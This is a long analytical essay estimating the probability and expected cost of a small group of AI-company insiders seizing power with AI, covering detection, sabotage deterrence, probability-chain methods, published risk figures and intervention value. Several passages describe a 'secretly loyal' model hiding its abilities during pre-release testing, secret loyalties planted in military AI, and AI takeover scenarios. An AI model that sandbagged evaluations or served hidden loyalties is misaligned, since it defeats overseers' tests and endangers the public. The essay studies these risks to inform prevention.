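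The hardware is much more visible. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, note that frontier AI needs billions of dollars' worth of equipment in data centres that are too large and too hot to bury easily. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, had already argued that developers might eventually hide data centres underground or spread the work over many sites. Seeing a data centre reveals little about capability and nothing about intentions, because satellite images don't show whether its chips are serving a chatbot or running a secret research project.

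Hardware can be a misleading guide to how capable a developer's AI is. The Chinese company DeepSeek needed much less infrastructure for its R1 model than American developers had used for theirs, and the model's release in January 2025 surprised senior officials of both the Biden and Trump administrations. Jason Ross Arnold's *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) uses this example to argue that governments also need to track advances in algorithms and data efficiency, which can't be photographed.

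Spies can learn about those advances from inside. Hendrycks and Khoja describe security at most AI laboratories as remarkably lax, and Wildeford and Delaney think China could very likely steal an American model if it wanted to. Theft would reveal how good the insiders' AI was, and it could also end their exclusive access, because the thief would have a copy. Better security would protect the public from many dangers, but it would also make the leading company's work harder for foreign governments to see.

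Governments could also discover capability through access to models before release, which Anthropic accepted in June 2026. Testers can compare a model with what the company has said about it, and they might notice a sudden jump in capability. But this helps only with models that a company means to release. The twenty insiders could submit an ordinary product and keep the better system for themselves. A secretly loyal model might also hide its abilities during the test.

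Tests would catch more if they covered models used only inside a company and if testers could compare the results with the company's chip use. A developer that kept buying more computing power but showed little progress would then attract attention, as the missing physics papers did in 1942. This mismatch would be a reason to inspect but wouldn't prove a plot, since it could have an innocent explanation, such as a failed training run.

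None of these methods reveals intentions directly, so to learn them outsiders probably need help from one of the twenty insiders, from an employee who finds something odd in the training data, or from investigators who can read the company's internal messages. An employee also needs a way to report outside the chain of command, because the insiders may run the company's complaints procedure.

### Sabotage as a response

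A foreign government that noticed the preparations might sabotage them. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expect states to do this to any rival project that seems about to give its owner dominance. They call the result "mutual assured AI malfunction", or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. A state would begin with covert sabotage, then move to open cyberattacks, strikes on data centres and finally wider hostilities. Knowing this, no state should expect a bid for dominance to succeed. Unlike nuclear retaliation, which follows an attack, this sabotage would come before the feared weapon is ready.

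Hendrycks and Khoja write that an American promise to use superintelligence peacefully would not reassure Russia. A foreign state might therefore attack the insiders' data centres out of fear of the United States, without suspecting a plot. Hiding their intentions would help the twenty against their own government but might not help them against China.

The main dispute is whether states would notice in time. Arnold's essay in AI Frontiers describes two errors a government could make: missing a real breakthrough, or mistaking a large cloud-computing project for a bid for dominance and attacking without cause. The second error is more likely if the government fears that a breakthrough could come quickly, because waiting for better evidence then looks dangerous.

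Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections give rivals months to years between fully automated AI research and superintelligence, which they consider plenty of time. They also propose fully automated research as the line that states should not cross. *Refining MAIM* (2025), an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, objects that this line is at about the last point when anyone could react. Automation will also increase in small steps, so a company may never clearly cross the line on a particular day. Hendrycks and Khoja think vague limits can still deter, and give the example of the United States, which does not say exactly which cyberattacks would bring a nuclear response.

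MIRI finds another problem with the proposal that states threaten sabotage to demand inspections. A government's threat is believable only if it can already tell when a rival has crossed the line, and it may need the inspections for that. Spying partly solves this problem, at least while laboratories remain easy to penetrate.

Observers can notice a project and still misjudge it, as Leahy did. In *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, a review of the debate, Delaney thinks China will watch American AI closely. But he adds that influential people in China are more sceptical than Americans that today's language models can grow into superintelligence, so their government could follow every step and still be caught unprepared.

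Critics also doubt that sabotage would achieve enough. A developer can restore a saved copy of its model, and MIRI notes that Stuxnet, a computer worm built to destroy Iranian nuclear equipment, probably affected only 11 per cent of the centrifuges it could have reached. In the tabletop exercises the MIRI essay describes, the United States and China regularly sabotaged each other's projects, but neither stopped the other. Missiles would do more damage, and TechRadar's *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI* mentions that Iran has already hit Amazon data centres with them. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if projects become very resistant to cyberattack, only the threat of missiles will be left, and deterrence will become dangerously unstable.

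A strike on a nuclear power could start a war, which makes the threat of one harder to believe. Wildeford and Delaney note that the 2018 American nuclear policy allowed for a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. American threats against China face the same problem. Jacob Stokes, a former Obama-era official at the Center for a New American Security, has urged Washington to work out what intelligence would justify increasingly aggressive action against Chinese AI, according to Azernews' *Former Obama-era official urges US to prepare extreme measures*. *Military strikes on China's data centers?*, an editorial in the Chinese state-run Global Times, called talk of attacking such infrastructure indistinguishable from terrorism.

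The threat may also fail to deter even if everyone believes it. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, observe that a state that gives up its programme loses about as much as one whose programme is sabotaged, so it may as well continue. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the leader would still have to spend heavily on protection, which would slow it down, and that everyone else would take its refusal to negotiate as a warning.

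Delaney gives a 70 per cent chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone had superintelligence. If so, he gives a 60 per cent chance that China would delay American AI by at least six months through sabotage, and then 60 per cent that the United States would back down:

0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6 ≈ 25 per cent

For the running case the first two steps matter most, and their combined probability is 42 per cent. A six-month delay is longer than the insiders' four-month lead, so it could let a rival catch up even if the American government didn't give in. These are one analyst's guesses about a contest between states, and they apply only if the insiders' project looks to China like an American bid for dominance.

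Some researchers at RAND, an American policy institute, would rely less on detecting a rival's preparations in time. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, propose making the AI ecosystem more resilient, and Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, combines resilience with mutual restraint. If armed forces and power grids can keep working after a surprise attack, a small team has less to gain from secrecy. The team's own government would still have to protect itself against systems it already trusts that are secretly loyal to the team.

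### Secrecy in the running case

The three secrets would probably last for very different lengths of time.

| What the insiders might hide | Who could find out | How long it might last |
|---|---|---|
| That the company builds advanced AI | Anyone | Already public |
| How good their best system is | Staff who test it, foreign spies, rival companies, government testers with access to internal models | Months, perhaps longer with strong security |
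| That they plan to take over | One of the twenty, staff or auditors who find the secret loyalty, investigators | Possibly years if nobody looks for it |

A foreign government that learned of the plan could tell Washington, which would be easier than sabotage. Officials might suspect a trick to damage America's leading company, but they could check the warning by questioning staff and inspecting the models. If they believed it, they could act as quickly as they did against Anthropic in June 2026.

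The longer the plan takes, the more likely it is to be discovered. At the illustrative 20 per cent yearly chance of discovery, a six-month plan has about an 11 per cent chance of coming out, and a five-year plan 67 per cent. The insiders would therefore want a fast route, such as hacking, but that works only once armed forces depend heavily on autonomous weapons. Secret loyalty can begin earlier, but every army that tests the system and every new version of the model gives somebody another chance to find it.

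## Putting a probability on the scenario

The twenty insiders can take over only if several things happen in turn. The simplest way to estimate the probability is to list these steps, judge the chance of each on the assumption that all the earlier ones have happened, and multiply:

P(takeover) = P(lead) × P(enough | lead) × P(try | lead, enough) × P(nobody stops them | lead, enough, try)

The vertical bar means "given that". The estimate covers one group at one company over the next fifteen years. All the figures are illustrative.

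| Step | Chance | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| A few insiders get sole use of AI well ahead of any rival's | 0.5 | 1 in 2 |
| The lead is large enough to take over if nobody interferes | 0.2 | 1 in 10 |
| They try | 0.1 | 1 in 100 |
| Nobody stops them | 0.1 | 1 in 1,000 |

The first figure is high because companies already use models internally before they release them, and a few people could restrict access further. The second is much lower because automating armies will probably take years, while the leading companies are only months apart. The third reflects how few people want to rule the world and how hard it would be to find twenty of them who work together.

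The fourth figure includes the chance of staying hidden. A five-year plan with a 20 per cent yearly risk of discovery has about a 33 per cent chance of going undiscovered. If discovery always ended the plan, setting the fourth figure at 0.1 would mean that an undiscovered plan had only a 30 per cent chance of surviving everything else, such as a quarrel among the insiders or resistance from nuclear powers once the group acted openly.

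The conditions in the formula are easy to forget. The third step should be an estimate of how likely insiders are to attempt to seize power if they believe they have a decisive lead, not of how many technology executives would ever attempt it. Insiders who believe they have such a lead have much more reason to try than those who don't.

### How far the answer moves

The next table changes one step at a time and keeps the other three at their original values. The last row changes all four.

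| Step | Low value | Result | High value | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sole use of AI well ahead | 0.1 | 1 in 5,000 | 0.9 | 1 in 560 |
| Lead is enough | 0.02 | 1 in 10,000 | 0.6 | 1 in 330 |
| They try | 0.01 | 1 in 10,000 | 0.5 | 1 in 200 |
| Nobody stops them | 0.01 | 1 in 10,000 | 0.5 | 1 in 200 |
| All four | | 1 in 5 million | | 1 in 7 |

The first step already has a probability of one half, so more research on it could at most double the overall estimate. Revising either of the last two steps within the ranges shown could raise the estimate fivefold, so they deserve more of an assessor's time.

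Someone who can't decide between the low, middle and high values should not simply use the middle ones. Suppose the three values are equally likely for every step, and that the steps vary separately. The right probability is then the product of the averages:

0.5 × 0.273 × 0.203 × 0.203 ≈ 0.0057

That is about 1 in 177, more than five times the original estimate, because the high values raise the result more than the low values lower it.

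The probabilities of the four steps may also rise and fall together. If AI turns out to be far more powerful than most people expect, the lead is more likely to be enough and the plot is harder to stop. Suppose an assessor gives equal weight to three views, one with low values for all four steps, one with middle values and one with high values. The average is then about 4.5 per cent, and nearly all of it comes from the high view. Even a weight of 1 in 100 on that view would contribute 0.135 per cent, which is more than the original estimate. A sceptic therefore needs reasons to reject the high values, not just a low best guess. But a third is a lot of weight to give a view in which insiders with a decisive lead try to take over half the time and succeed in half of their attempts.

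### Stories with hidden steps, and chains that are too long

A good story makes a takeover seem more likely than it is. Each event leads naturally to the next, so the reader doesn't notice how many of them had to turn out well for the plotters. If a takeover requires five steps, and each has a 70 per cent chance of happening given that the earlier ones did, the chance that all five happen is only about 17 per cent. Steckler calls this "compounding unlikelihood" in his case against a military takeover by rogue AI.

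He also lists three ways AI might gain military power: seizing existing weapons, building its own, or getting armed forces to stand down through threats or persuasion. Each route becomes less likely with every step it requires, but because the routes are alternatives, their probabilities add up. Three mutually exclusive routes with a 2 per cent chance each have a combined chance of 6 per cent.

Yudkowsky has warned of the opposite error, which he calls the multiple-stage fallacy. His best-known example is a forecast by Nate Silver, an American election analyst, who gave Donald Trump a 2 per cent chance of winning the Republican nomination for the 2016 election. Silver described six stages that Trump had to get through and gave him a 50 per cent chance at each, which multiplies to about 1.6 per cent (van Gelder, 2016, *The multi stage fallacy and the 10 lock problem*). Yudkowsky objected that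 a candidate who has survived five stages is probably much stronger than he first seemed, so his chance at the sixth should be well above 50 per cent. If the chances had instead been 50, 60, 70, 80, 90 and 90 per cent, the total would have been about 14 per cent. Trump's nomination does not by itself show that 2 per cent was wrong, since events with that probability happen one time in fifty, but Yudkowsky's objection to the method does not depend on the result.

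Long chains also magnify small errors. Suppose a scenario has ten steps, each with a true conditional chance of 95 per cent, but a cautious assessor gives each step only 80 per cent. The scenario's true probability is about 60 per cent, but the assessor's estimate is about 11 per cent. A sceptic can produce almost any low number by splitting the steps further.

A step in the chain may also be unnecessary. For example, a group might not need its lead to last until the end, because a secret loyalty in military systems might survive after rivals had caught up. A chain that treats such a step as essential leaves out every route that avoids it.

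Yudkowsky's other example was Jeff Kaufman's estimate of how likely cryonics, freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them, was to work. In a reply, *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, Kaufman rejects the suggestion that motivated scepticism produced the low result. Kaufman wanted cryonics to work, and had chosen the probability that would justify signing up before building the model. Kaufman also thinks that going through the steps helps people avoid the planning fallacy, the habit of expecting projects to go more smoothly than they do.

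Kaufman is right to defend the method. Multiplying conditional probabilities is valid for any number of steps, and Yudkowsky's complaint is about the numbers that people put in. A few broad steps are safer than many narrow ones. A funder would also do well to copy Kaufman's precaution of writing down, before calculating, what probability would change the decision.

Adding up the chances of different routes to a takeover can go wrong too, by making the total too high. *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes this as the reverse of the multiple-stage fallacy. Suppose there are ten independent routes, each with a true chance of 1 per cent, but the assessor gives each 3 per cent because that feels like the lowest respectable guess. The assessor would then estimate a 26 per cent chance that at least one succeeds, when the true chance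 is about 10 per cent. Long lists can also count the same route twice under different names. For example, "a chief executive uses secretly loyal AI" and "insiders corrupt military software" may describe the same plot.

### Forethought's 23 and 8 per cent

*Paths to extreme power concentration* (nonplus, 2026), published in Forethought's newsletter in November 2026, adds up routes in this way. It gives a chance of about 23 per cent that fewer than 25 people end up controlling humanity's future. Most of that probability comes from routes involving a head of government. The two largest routes are an autocracy that overtakes the democracies in AI, and a democratic head of government who joins forces with a leading AI company. Routes with a company leader but no head of government come to about 8 per cent. That figure is lower mainly because the company's own government could notice the company's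 growing power and step in.

These figures assume that superintelligence arrives this century and that somebody solves the alignment problem, so that AI systems reliably do what the people controlling them intend. They combine nonplus's gut estimates with a simple model whose inputs are more detailed gut estimates. Such a model can make the guesses consistent with one another, but it adds no independent evidence. The ranges around the figures are wide.

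To turn 23 per cent into an unconditional figure, let C stand for both conditions being true:

P(takeover) = P(C) × 0.23 + P(not C) × P(takeover | not C)

P(C) is the chance of superintelligence this century multiplied by the chance that people solve alignment if it comes. The table gives only the first of these two chances.

| Superintelligence this century | Alignment solved, if so | 23% becomes | 8% becomes |
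|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.8 | 16.6% | 5.8% |
| 0.8 | 0.5 | 9.2% | 3.2% |
| 0.5 | 0.3 | 3.5% | 1.2% |

The second part needs a separate guess. In the middle row, the conditions fail 60 per cent of the time. If a small group still had a 1 per cent chance of taking over in those cases, the second part would add 0.6 percentage points to the total.

Published forecasts can help with the first column. In Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, Scott Alexander gives a 50 per cent chance by 2034, and 75 per cent by 2045, of AI able to do nine-tenths of knowledge-work jobs. Superintelligence is harder to achieve, but 55 years of the century would remain after 2045 to develop it. A figure of 0.8 or above therefore seems reasonable if one accepts his dates. The chance of solving alignment is much harder to judge, and it affects the result just as much.

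The 23 per cent figure also covers more than a surprise takeover by a small team. It would include an autocracy that overtook the democracies openly over many years, with millions of people working for the state, because only a few people at the top would be in control.

The 8 per cent is closer to the running case. With the middle row's values it becomes 3.2 per cent, which is 32 times the estimate for the twenty insiders. Part of the gap comes from scope, since the larger estimate covers every leading company for the rest of the century. About five fifteen-year periods remain before 2100, and five separate chances of 1 in 1,000 make about 0.5 per cent. The remaining sixfold difference must come from different guesses about the steps. For example, raising the chance that the lead is enough to 0.4, that the group tries to 0.2 and that nobody stops them to 0.16 would close it. None of these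 changes is outlandish, so the two estimates conflict less than they appear to.

At the high end, the forum post *Concentration risk is probably more important than alignment* gives a probability of more than 50 per cent that stable autocracy is the default outcome of the present course. The estimate relies on the author's own simulation, which the author expects to be wrong in specific ways. A stable autocracy could also be ruled by a group much larger than a small team, so the figure is only weak evidence of how likely a small team is to take over the world.

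### Takeover by AI systems is a different event

The most publicized probabilities in this field mostly concern AI that nobody controls. In lectures in November 2026, Christiano said the chance of an AI takeover would be roughly even if developers built AI as quickly and easily as they could. He defined a takeover as AI systems pursuing their own goals and deciding what happens on Earth, with humans unable to stop them. He hopes the chance is much lower because he doesn't expect developers to build AI that way, but he thinks the risk would still be exceptionally high under realistic policies.

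Christiano gave shorter-term figures in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. According to the blog thezvi, he put the risk of losing control within a year closer to 10 per cent than 1 per cent, and the chance of superintelligence in that time at about one in three if development does not slow down.

These are estimates of AI takeover, not of whether twenty people will rule the world. The two events largely depend on opposite conditions. Forethought's figure assumes that people have solved alignment, while AI systems are most likely to take over if people have not. Someone who becomes more worried about Christiano's scenario therefore usually has reason to lower the probability of alignment in the table above, which reduces the chance of a lasting takeover by humans. The insiders also need reliable AI, because if their system only appears to obey them, they may carry out the first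 half of a takeover and then lose control.

It may be hard to tell a human takeover from an AI takeover while events are unfolding. A footnote in *New 80k problem profile*, a forum post introducing an article on power concentration by the careers charity 80,000 Hours, mentions the complaint that most takeovers would involve both humans and AI systems seeking power. An assessor can still separate the two by asking who would be in control at the end. For a measure that reduces both risks, such as inspecting models for hidden aims, it makes sense to add the two probabilities. A rule about who may command military AI would probably help mostly by preventing human coups.

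Extinction is a separate question from takeover, since a small group could rule the world and leave almost everyone alive. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, put the chance of human extinction from AI within the next decade at more than 10 per cent, according to the L.A. Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). In *The problem with P(doom)*, the economist Tim Harford (2026) reports much lower figures from a project that uses AI systems as forecasters. The forecast chance of AI killing roughly a billion people was less than 0.5 per cent by 2030 and less than 5 per cent by 2050.

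Hanson is even more sceptical. In a debate about AI doom he argued for a probability below 1 per cent, multiplying the probabilities of a series of doubtful assumptions. His opponent counted seven, and seven assumptions at 50 per cent each give 0.8 per cent. His opponent raised Yudkowsky's objection, arguing that if an AI has already improved by orders of magnitude and has goals that conflict with ours, people are much less likely to be able to monitor it and shut it down. Hanson's figure also concerns rogue AI, but his main reason for doubt applies to human plotters as well. If one project cannot pull far ahead of the world economy, neither its AI nor its staff will gain a decisive lead. An assessor who finds that convincing should lower the probabilities of the first two steps in the running case.

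### The chance that the argument itself is wrong

A calculation can only give the probability of an event if the argument behind the calculation is sound. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, show how to allow for the possibility that it isn't. If X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument is sound, then:

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

Suppose a careful report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. The argument looks very solid, so we allow only a 1 in 1,000 chance that it is flawed, and if it is flawed we still think the catastrophe very unlikely, at 1 in 1,000. Then:

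P(X) = 0.000000001 × 0.999 + 0.001 × 0.001 ≈ 0.000001

The result is about one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure of one in a billion. If the catastrophe happened, a mistake in the report would be a far more likely explanation than an accident that improbable.

A 1 in 1,000 chance of a flaw is a low estimate. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal were scrutinised as closely as the best ones. Hospital staff get a drug's dose wrong about 1 to 2 per cent of the time, even though they have strong reasons to be careful.

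Errors can enter through the theory, the model or the calculation. Lord Kelvin put the age of the Earth at 20 to 40 million years because his theory omitted heat from radioactivity, which was then unknown. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test had an adequate theory, but their model left out the contribution of one form of lithium, and the bomb exploded with a force of 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4 to 8. NASA lost a Mars probe in 1999 through a simple calculation error, when one piece of software used imperial units and another required metric.

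Safety analyses for particle accelerators show how the chance of a flawed argument affects very small risk estimates. One influential paper put the risk that an American collider would create a dangerous form of matter below two in a billion per year. Its argument had about thirty steps, so even a 1 in 10,000 chance of error in each would give a 0.3 per cent chance of a mistake somewhere. Five years after the collider started running, Max Tegmark and Bostrom noticed that the Earth's survival so far is weaker evidence of safety than it looks, since nobody would be alive to observe its destruction. After correcting for this, they still found a risk below one in a trillion per year. The flaw didn't overturn the paper's conclusion, but nobody could be sure of that until they had found it.

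Some official figures are even smaller. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that the physicist Michelangelo Mangano, who co-wrote a safety analysis for the Large Hadron Collider, spoke of probabilities of less than 10⁻⁴⁰. Such a figure may follow from the physics, but human arguments are far too unreliable to justify it as an overall probability.

The same applies to a sceptic who multiplies nine steps at one in ten each and concludes that the insiders' chance is one in a billion. If there is a 1 in 100 chance that the chain misdescribes how power works, and a 1 in 1,000 chance of a takeover in that case, the total is about 1 in 100,000. The correction matters less for larger estimates. For the running case, suppose there is a 20 per cent chance that the four-step argument is badly wrong, and a 1 per cent chance of takeover if so:

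0.001 × 0.8 + 0.01 × 0.2 = 0.0028

Suppose an argument puts the chance of a takeover at 1 in 1,000, but there is a one-in-five chance that the argument is wrong. If the chance of a takeover would then be 1 in 100, the overall estimate rises to about 1 in 360. If a takeover would instead be impossible, the estimate falls only to 1 in 1,250. Allowing for error can therefore raise a small estimate several times over, but can lower it by no more than the chance of error, here a fifth.

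Allowing for the chance that an argument is wrong can also lower a high estimate. If there were a 30 per cent chance that Forethought's routes were misconceived, and the true risk in that case were 5 per cent, the estimate of 23 per cent would fall to 17.6 per cent.

The second term, however, needs its own justification, because the possibility of being wrong does not support any particular figure for the chance of a takeover in that case. That chance is usually the hardest number in the formula to estimate. Ord and colleagues also apply their argument to itself. Even if there is a 90 per cent chance that they are mistaken and we should accept reports at face value, the one-in-a-billion risk rises to about one in ten million.

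The best remedy is a second argument that doesn't rely on the first. An assessor might compare the four-step estimate with one based on the record of attempted coups, provided the choice of cases is defensible. Ord and colleagues also suggest having one team try to estimate the risk objectively and another try to show that the danger is real, with each criticizing the other's results.

### Whether such numbers mean anything

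Some critics think these estimates can't be made reliable, however carefully they are produced. Big Technology's *It's Time to Bring Some Sanity to the AI Risk Conversation* calls the risk of AI killing humanity "completely unquantifiable" and says adding a percentage makes guesswork look like mathematics. An essay in the Breakthrough Journal, whose authors have long criticized predictions of environmental apocalypse, urges readers to examine the assumptions and mathematics behind seemingly precise claims of catastrophe.

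People who give high estimates concede much of this. Christiano said that no quantitative model or comparable past events can settle whether the risk of an AI takeover is 10 per cent or 50 per cent, and that any number is somebody's opinion. The AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton has called 10 per cent "not unreasonable", but Harford reports that he added that nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate.

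But people who refuse to give a probability still have to decide how to act. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) compares AI with the Challenger space shuttle, whose engineers also had no large statistical trials to rely on before its final launch. It argues that decision-makers often have to work with imprecise and contested probabilities drawn from expert judgement, because doing nothing also has consequences. A board that rejects a safeguard as not worth the money has already judged the size of the risk. If it writes that judgement down as a probability, such as 1 in 1,000, and shows the steps behind it, a critic can at least say which step is wrong.

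The critics are right that a bare percentage deserves little trust. In the running case, 1 in 1,000 is a central guess, and defensible inputs could move it at least tenfold either way. Quoting it as 0.1 per cent without that range would give a false impression of accuracy. The estimate should be reported with its range and with the questions behind most of the disagreement: whether the lead would be enough, whether the group would try and whether anyone could stop it.

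Forecasters can also make some of these judgements testable. Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who studies forecasting, asks experts to predict something measurable by a fixed date, then checks who was right. Nobody could check a forecast of human extinction afterwards, and checking a forecast of a takeover would come too late to be much use. Harford describes a project involving Tetlock that therefore also asks about smaller disasters, such as AI causing the loss of a billion pounds or a thousand lives. An assessor of the running case could forecast whether, by 2030, an auditor will find a secret loyalty in a widely used model, or whether autonomous weapons will make up a decisive share of an army's combat power. The answers would help to correct the second and fourth steps while there was still time to use the result.

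## Computing the expected value of acting

Multiplying the probability of a takeover by how bad it would be measures the size of the problem. A funder also needs to know how much a particular action would change:

value of acting = p × r × S − C − H

Here p is the probability of a takeover if nobody takes the action, and r is the share of that probability the action removes. S is how much worse the world would be with a takeover than without one. C is the good the same money could do elsewhere, and H is the harm from the action's side effects. S, C and H must be measured in the same unit, such as lives.

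Take a $100 million programme that removes 1 per cent of the 1-in-1,000 risk from the twenty insiders. It lowers the probability of a takeover by:

0.001 × 0.01 = 0.00001, or 1 in 100,000

If a takeover would be as bad for people alive today as 100 million deaths, the programme does as much good as saving 1,000 lives for $100,000 each.

The calculation can also include future generations. If the new order lasted 10,000 years, with 100 million births a year, a trillion people would live under it. If it made each life a tenth worse, the loss would equal 100 billion lives. The programme's expected value would then be a million lives, at a cost of $100 per life.

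Whether either price is good depends on the alternatives. The best global health charities save a life for roughly $5,000, so a donor could save 20,000 lives with $100 million. American government agencies accept costs of about $10 million for each death a safety rule prevents, so they would treat the same sum as worth about ten lives. An agency might also count only Americans, who would bear perhaps 4 per cent of the loss. The table leaves out side effects.

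| Who decides, and whom they count | Benefit in lives | Cost in lives | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| US agency, Americans alive today | 40 | 10 | +30 |
| Donor, everyone alive today | 1,000 | 20,000 | −19,000 |
| Donor, future generations too | 1,000,000 | 20,000 | +980,000 |

The agency can justify the programme without counting future generations, but the donor can prefer it to health charities only if the stakes exceed 2 billion lives, which in practice means giving those generations a lot of weight.

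In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley apply the agency's argument to disasters that would kill at least 5 billion people. Using published estimates, they put the average American's risk of dying in a nuclear war, engineered pandemic or AI disaster over the next decade at about 1 per cent. They conclude that governments should spend much more on prevention even if future generations don't matter.

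They also warn that the argument from future generations "overshoots", because it would have governments impose extreme costs on living people for minuscule reductions in risk. In the running case, valuing a million lives at $10 million each would justify spending $10 trillion, about a third of America's annual output, to reduce the risk by 1 in 100,000. Voters would not accept that, so a government has good reason to rely on the first figure, but a donor doesn't need voters' consent and still has to decide how much the future counts.

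### How much is at stake

The figure of 100 million lives needs some defence, since a takeover could leave almost everyone alive. 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration* gives the example of the Khmer Rouge, who murdered a quarter of all Cambodians between 1975 and 1979. A quarter of the world today is about two billion people. A 5 per cent chance that the new rulers would kill the same share is therefore an expected loss of 100 million lives, not counting anyone's loss of freedom. Someone who thinks the chance is 0.5 per cent, and cares little about political rights for their own sake, would estimate 10 million.

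How much such rule would affect future generations depends mainly on how long it could last. Dictators have always died, depended on workers who could strike, and faced foreign rivals. 80,000 Hours argues that AI could remove all three limits. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), the philosopher Will MacAskill describes how a world ruler could assign an AI system to enforce a constitution, store copies of the system in several places, and reload the original to check that later versions still had the same goals.

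The rulers would not need all this on the first day. MacAskill suggests that a government secure for 10 years could use that time to secure the next 20, and then the next 40. Ten such rounds add up to 10,230 years. If the government has a 90 per cent chance of surviving each round, its chance of surviving all ten is about 35 per cent. At 50 per cent per round, that chance falls to about 1 in 1,000. How long the government is likely to last therefore depends mostly on whether rulers become harder to remove as time passes, and nobody has seen a government of this kind.

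A common objection is that the effects of anything short of extinction fade over long periods, as they have throughout history. MacAskill replies by comparing history to a roulette wheel, where the ball moves unpredictably at first but eventually settles in one slot. The comparison shows that stability can follow upheaval, but not that it is likely to. For that, MacAskill relies on his argument about technology. He also accepts that a dictator might later give up power.

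Other disasters also reduce the stakes. In the podcast episode *Evidence, Uncertainty, and Existential Risk*, the philosopher David Thorstad criticizes estimates that ignore background risk, the chance that something else ends civilization. If that chance were 10 per cent a century, civilization would last about ten more centuries on average. Preventing a takeover would then protect about 1,000 years instead of 10,000, and the stakes would fall from 100 billion lives to about 10 billion.

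How bad a takeover would be also depends heavily on who rules. Davidson (2025), in *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*, expects the people who seize power to be more self-obsessed and ruthless than average, and points out that humans can be cruel out of revenge or sadism. But he adds that people often behave badly to get or keep power, so a ruler whose power is secure might behave better. 80,000 Hours mentions that AI could also create enough wealth for everyone to live well if the rulers allowed it, though it does not find this very reassuring.

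The assumed loss of a tenth can come from a mixture of such rulers. Suppose there is a 1-in-20 chance that they make life worthless for everyone and an even chance that they make it a tenth worse:

0.05 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.1

The unlikely tyrants account for half of the total. They would account for more if they made life worse than not living at all.

In *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover*, Davidson tentatively concludes that a human takeover would be worse than an AI takeover. A commenter on the LessWrong version recalls that most people who had considered the question before reached the opposite view. Which takeover is worse matters when evaluating a programme that reduces the risk of one and raises the risk of the other.

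If only people alive today count, a takeover is one-eightieth as bad as extinction, which would kill all eight billion of them. If future generations also count, it is about a tenth as bad, because extinction prevents the trillion later lives and a takeover makes them a tenth worse. *Why are longtermists so much less focused on human*, a forum post on power concentration, attributes the gap partly to humans tending to have goals for which other humans are useful.

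Some people who give great weight to the future have concluded that they should concentrate on preventing existential catastrophes, meaning extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. MacAskill and Guive Assadi argue against this in Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026). They divide the value of an action into two parts:

change in value = (P₁ − P₀) × K₀ + P₁ × (K₁ − K₀)

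P₀ and P₁ are the chances of avoiding such a catastrophe without and with the action, and K₀ and K₁ are how good the future would be if people avoid it. In one of their examples, a strong world government would cut the risk of extinction from 1 per cent to zero, but would make the future 5 per cent worse. With K₀ set at 1, the result is:

0.01 × 1 + 1 × (−0.05) = −0.04

The world loses 4 per cent even though the government has removed all risk of extinction. A commenter on *Against Maxipok*, a forum post summarizing the paper, objects that most bad arrangements, if permanent, would leave less than a tenth of the future's value. In that case a lasting takeover would be nearly as bad as extinction, rather than a tenth as bad.

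The future stakes are 500 million lives if a takeover would last a century and make each life 5 per cent worse, but 50 trillion if it would last a million years and halve the value of each life. Both sets of assumptions are defensible, and the donor's threshold of 2 billion lies between the two figures. The estimate for living people is also a guess, but it varies much less and is based on what rulers have already done.

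### Harm from side effects

A programme to prevent a takeover can also make one more likely. 80,000 Hours warns that publicity might prompt ambitious people to attempt a takeover, or start a scramble in which each side tries to seize power because it expects the others to. Government oversight of AI companies could stop company staff from seizing power but make it easier for officials to do so.

Even a small effect of this kind could cancel the benefit. Suppose the chance of a takeover led by officials is 1 in 200, and the programme raises it by a five-hundredth of its value:

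1/200 × 1/500 = 1 in 100,000

That increase equals the reduction in the insiders' chance, so the money achieves nothing if the two takeovers would be equally bad. A funder should therefore estimate the programme's effect on every route to a takeover, not only the one it targets. Preventing concentration may also do harm, since a single AI developer would be under less pressure to neglect safety than several competing ones.

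### Why rough estimates with large payoffs come out too high

Funders compare many programmes and choose the one with the highest estimated value. That programme may be the best, or somebody may have overestimated it. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) showed that people who choose this way should expect the result to fall short of its estimate, even if no single estimate is biased.

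Suppose three programmes are all worth exactly zero, and the estimate of each has a random error that averages zero and has a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates will average 0.85. With ten programmes it will average 1.54. Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, gives a short proof that the problem is general:

estimate of chosen − true value of chosen ≥ estimate of best − true value of best

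"Best" means the option with the highest true value. The chosen option has an estimate at least as high as the best option's and a true value no higher, so the left side is at least as large as the right. The right side averages zero because the estimates are unbiased, so the left side averages at least zero.

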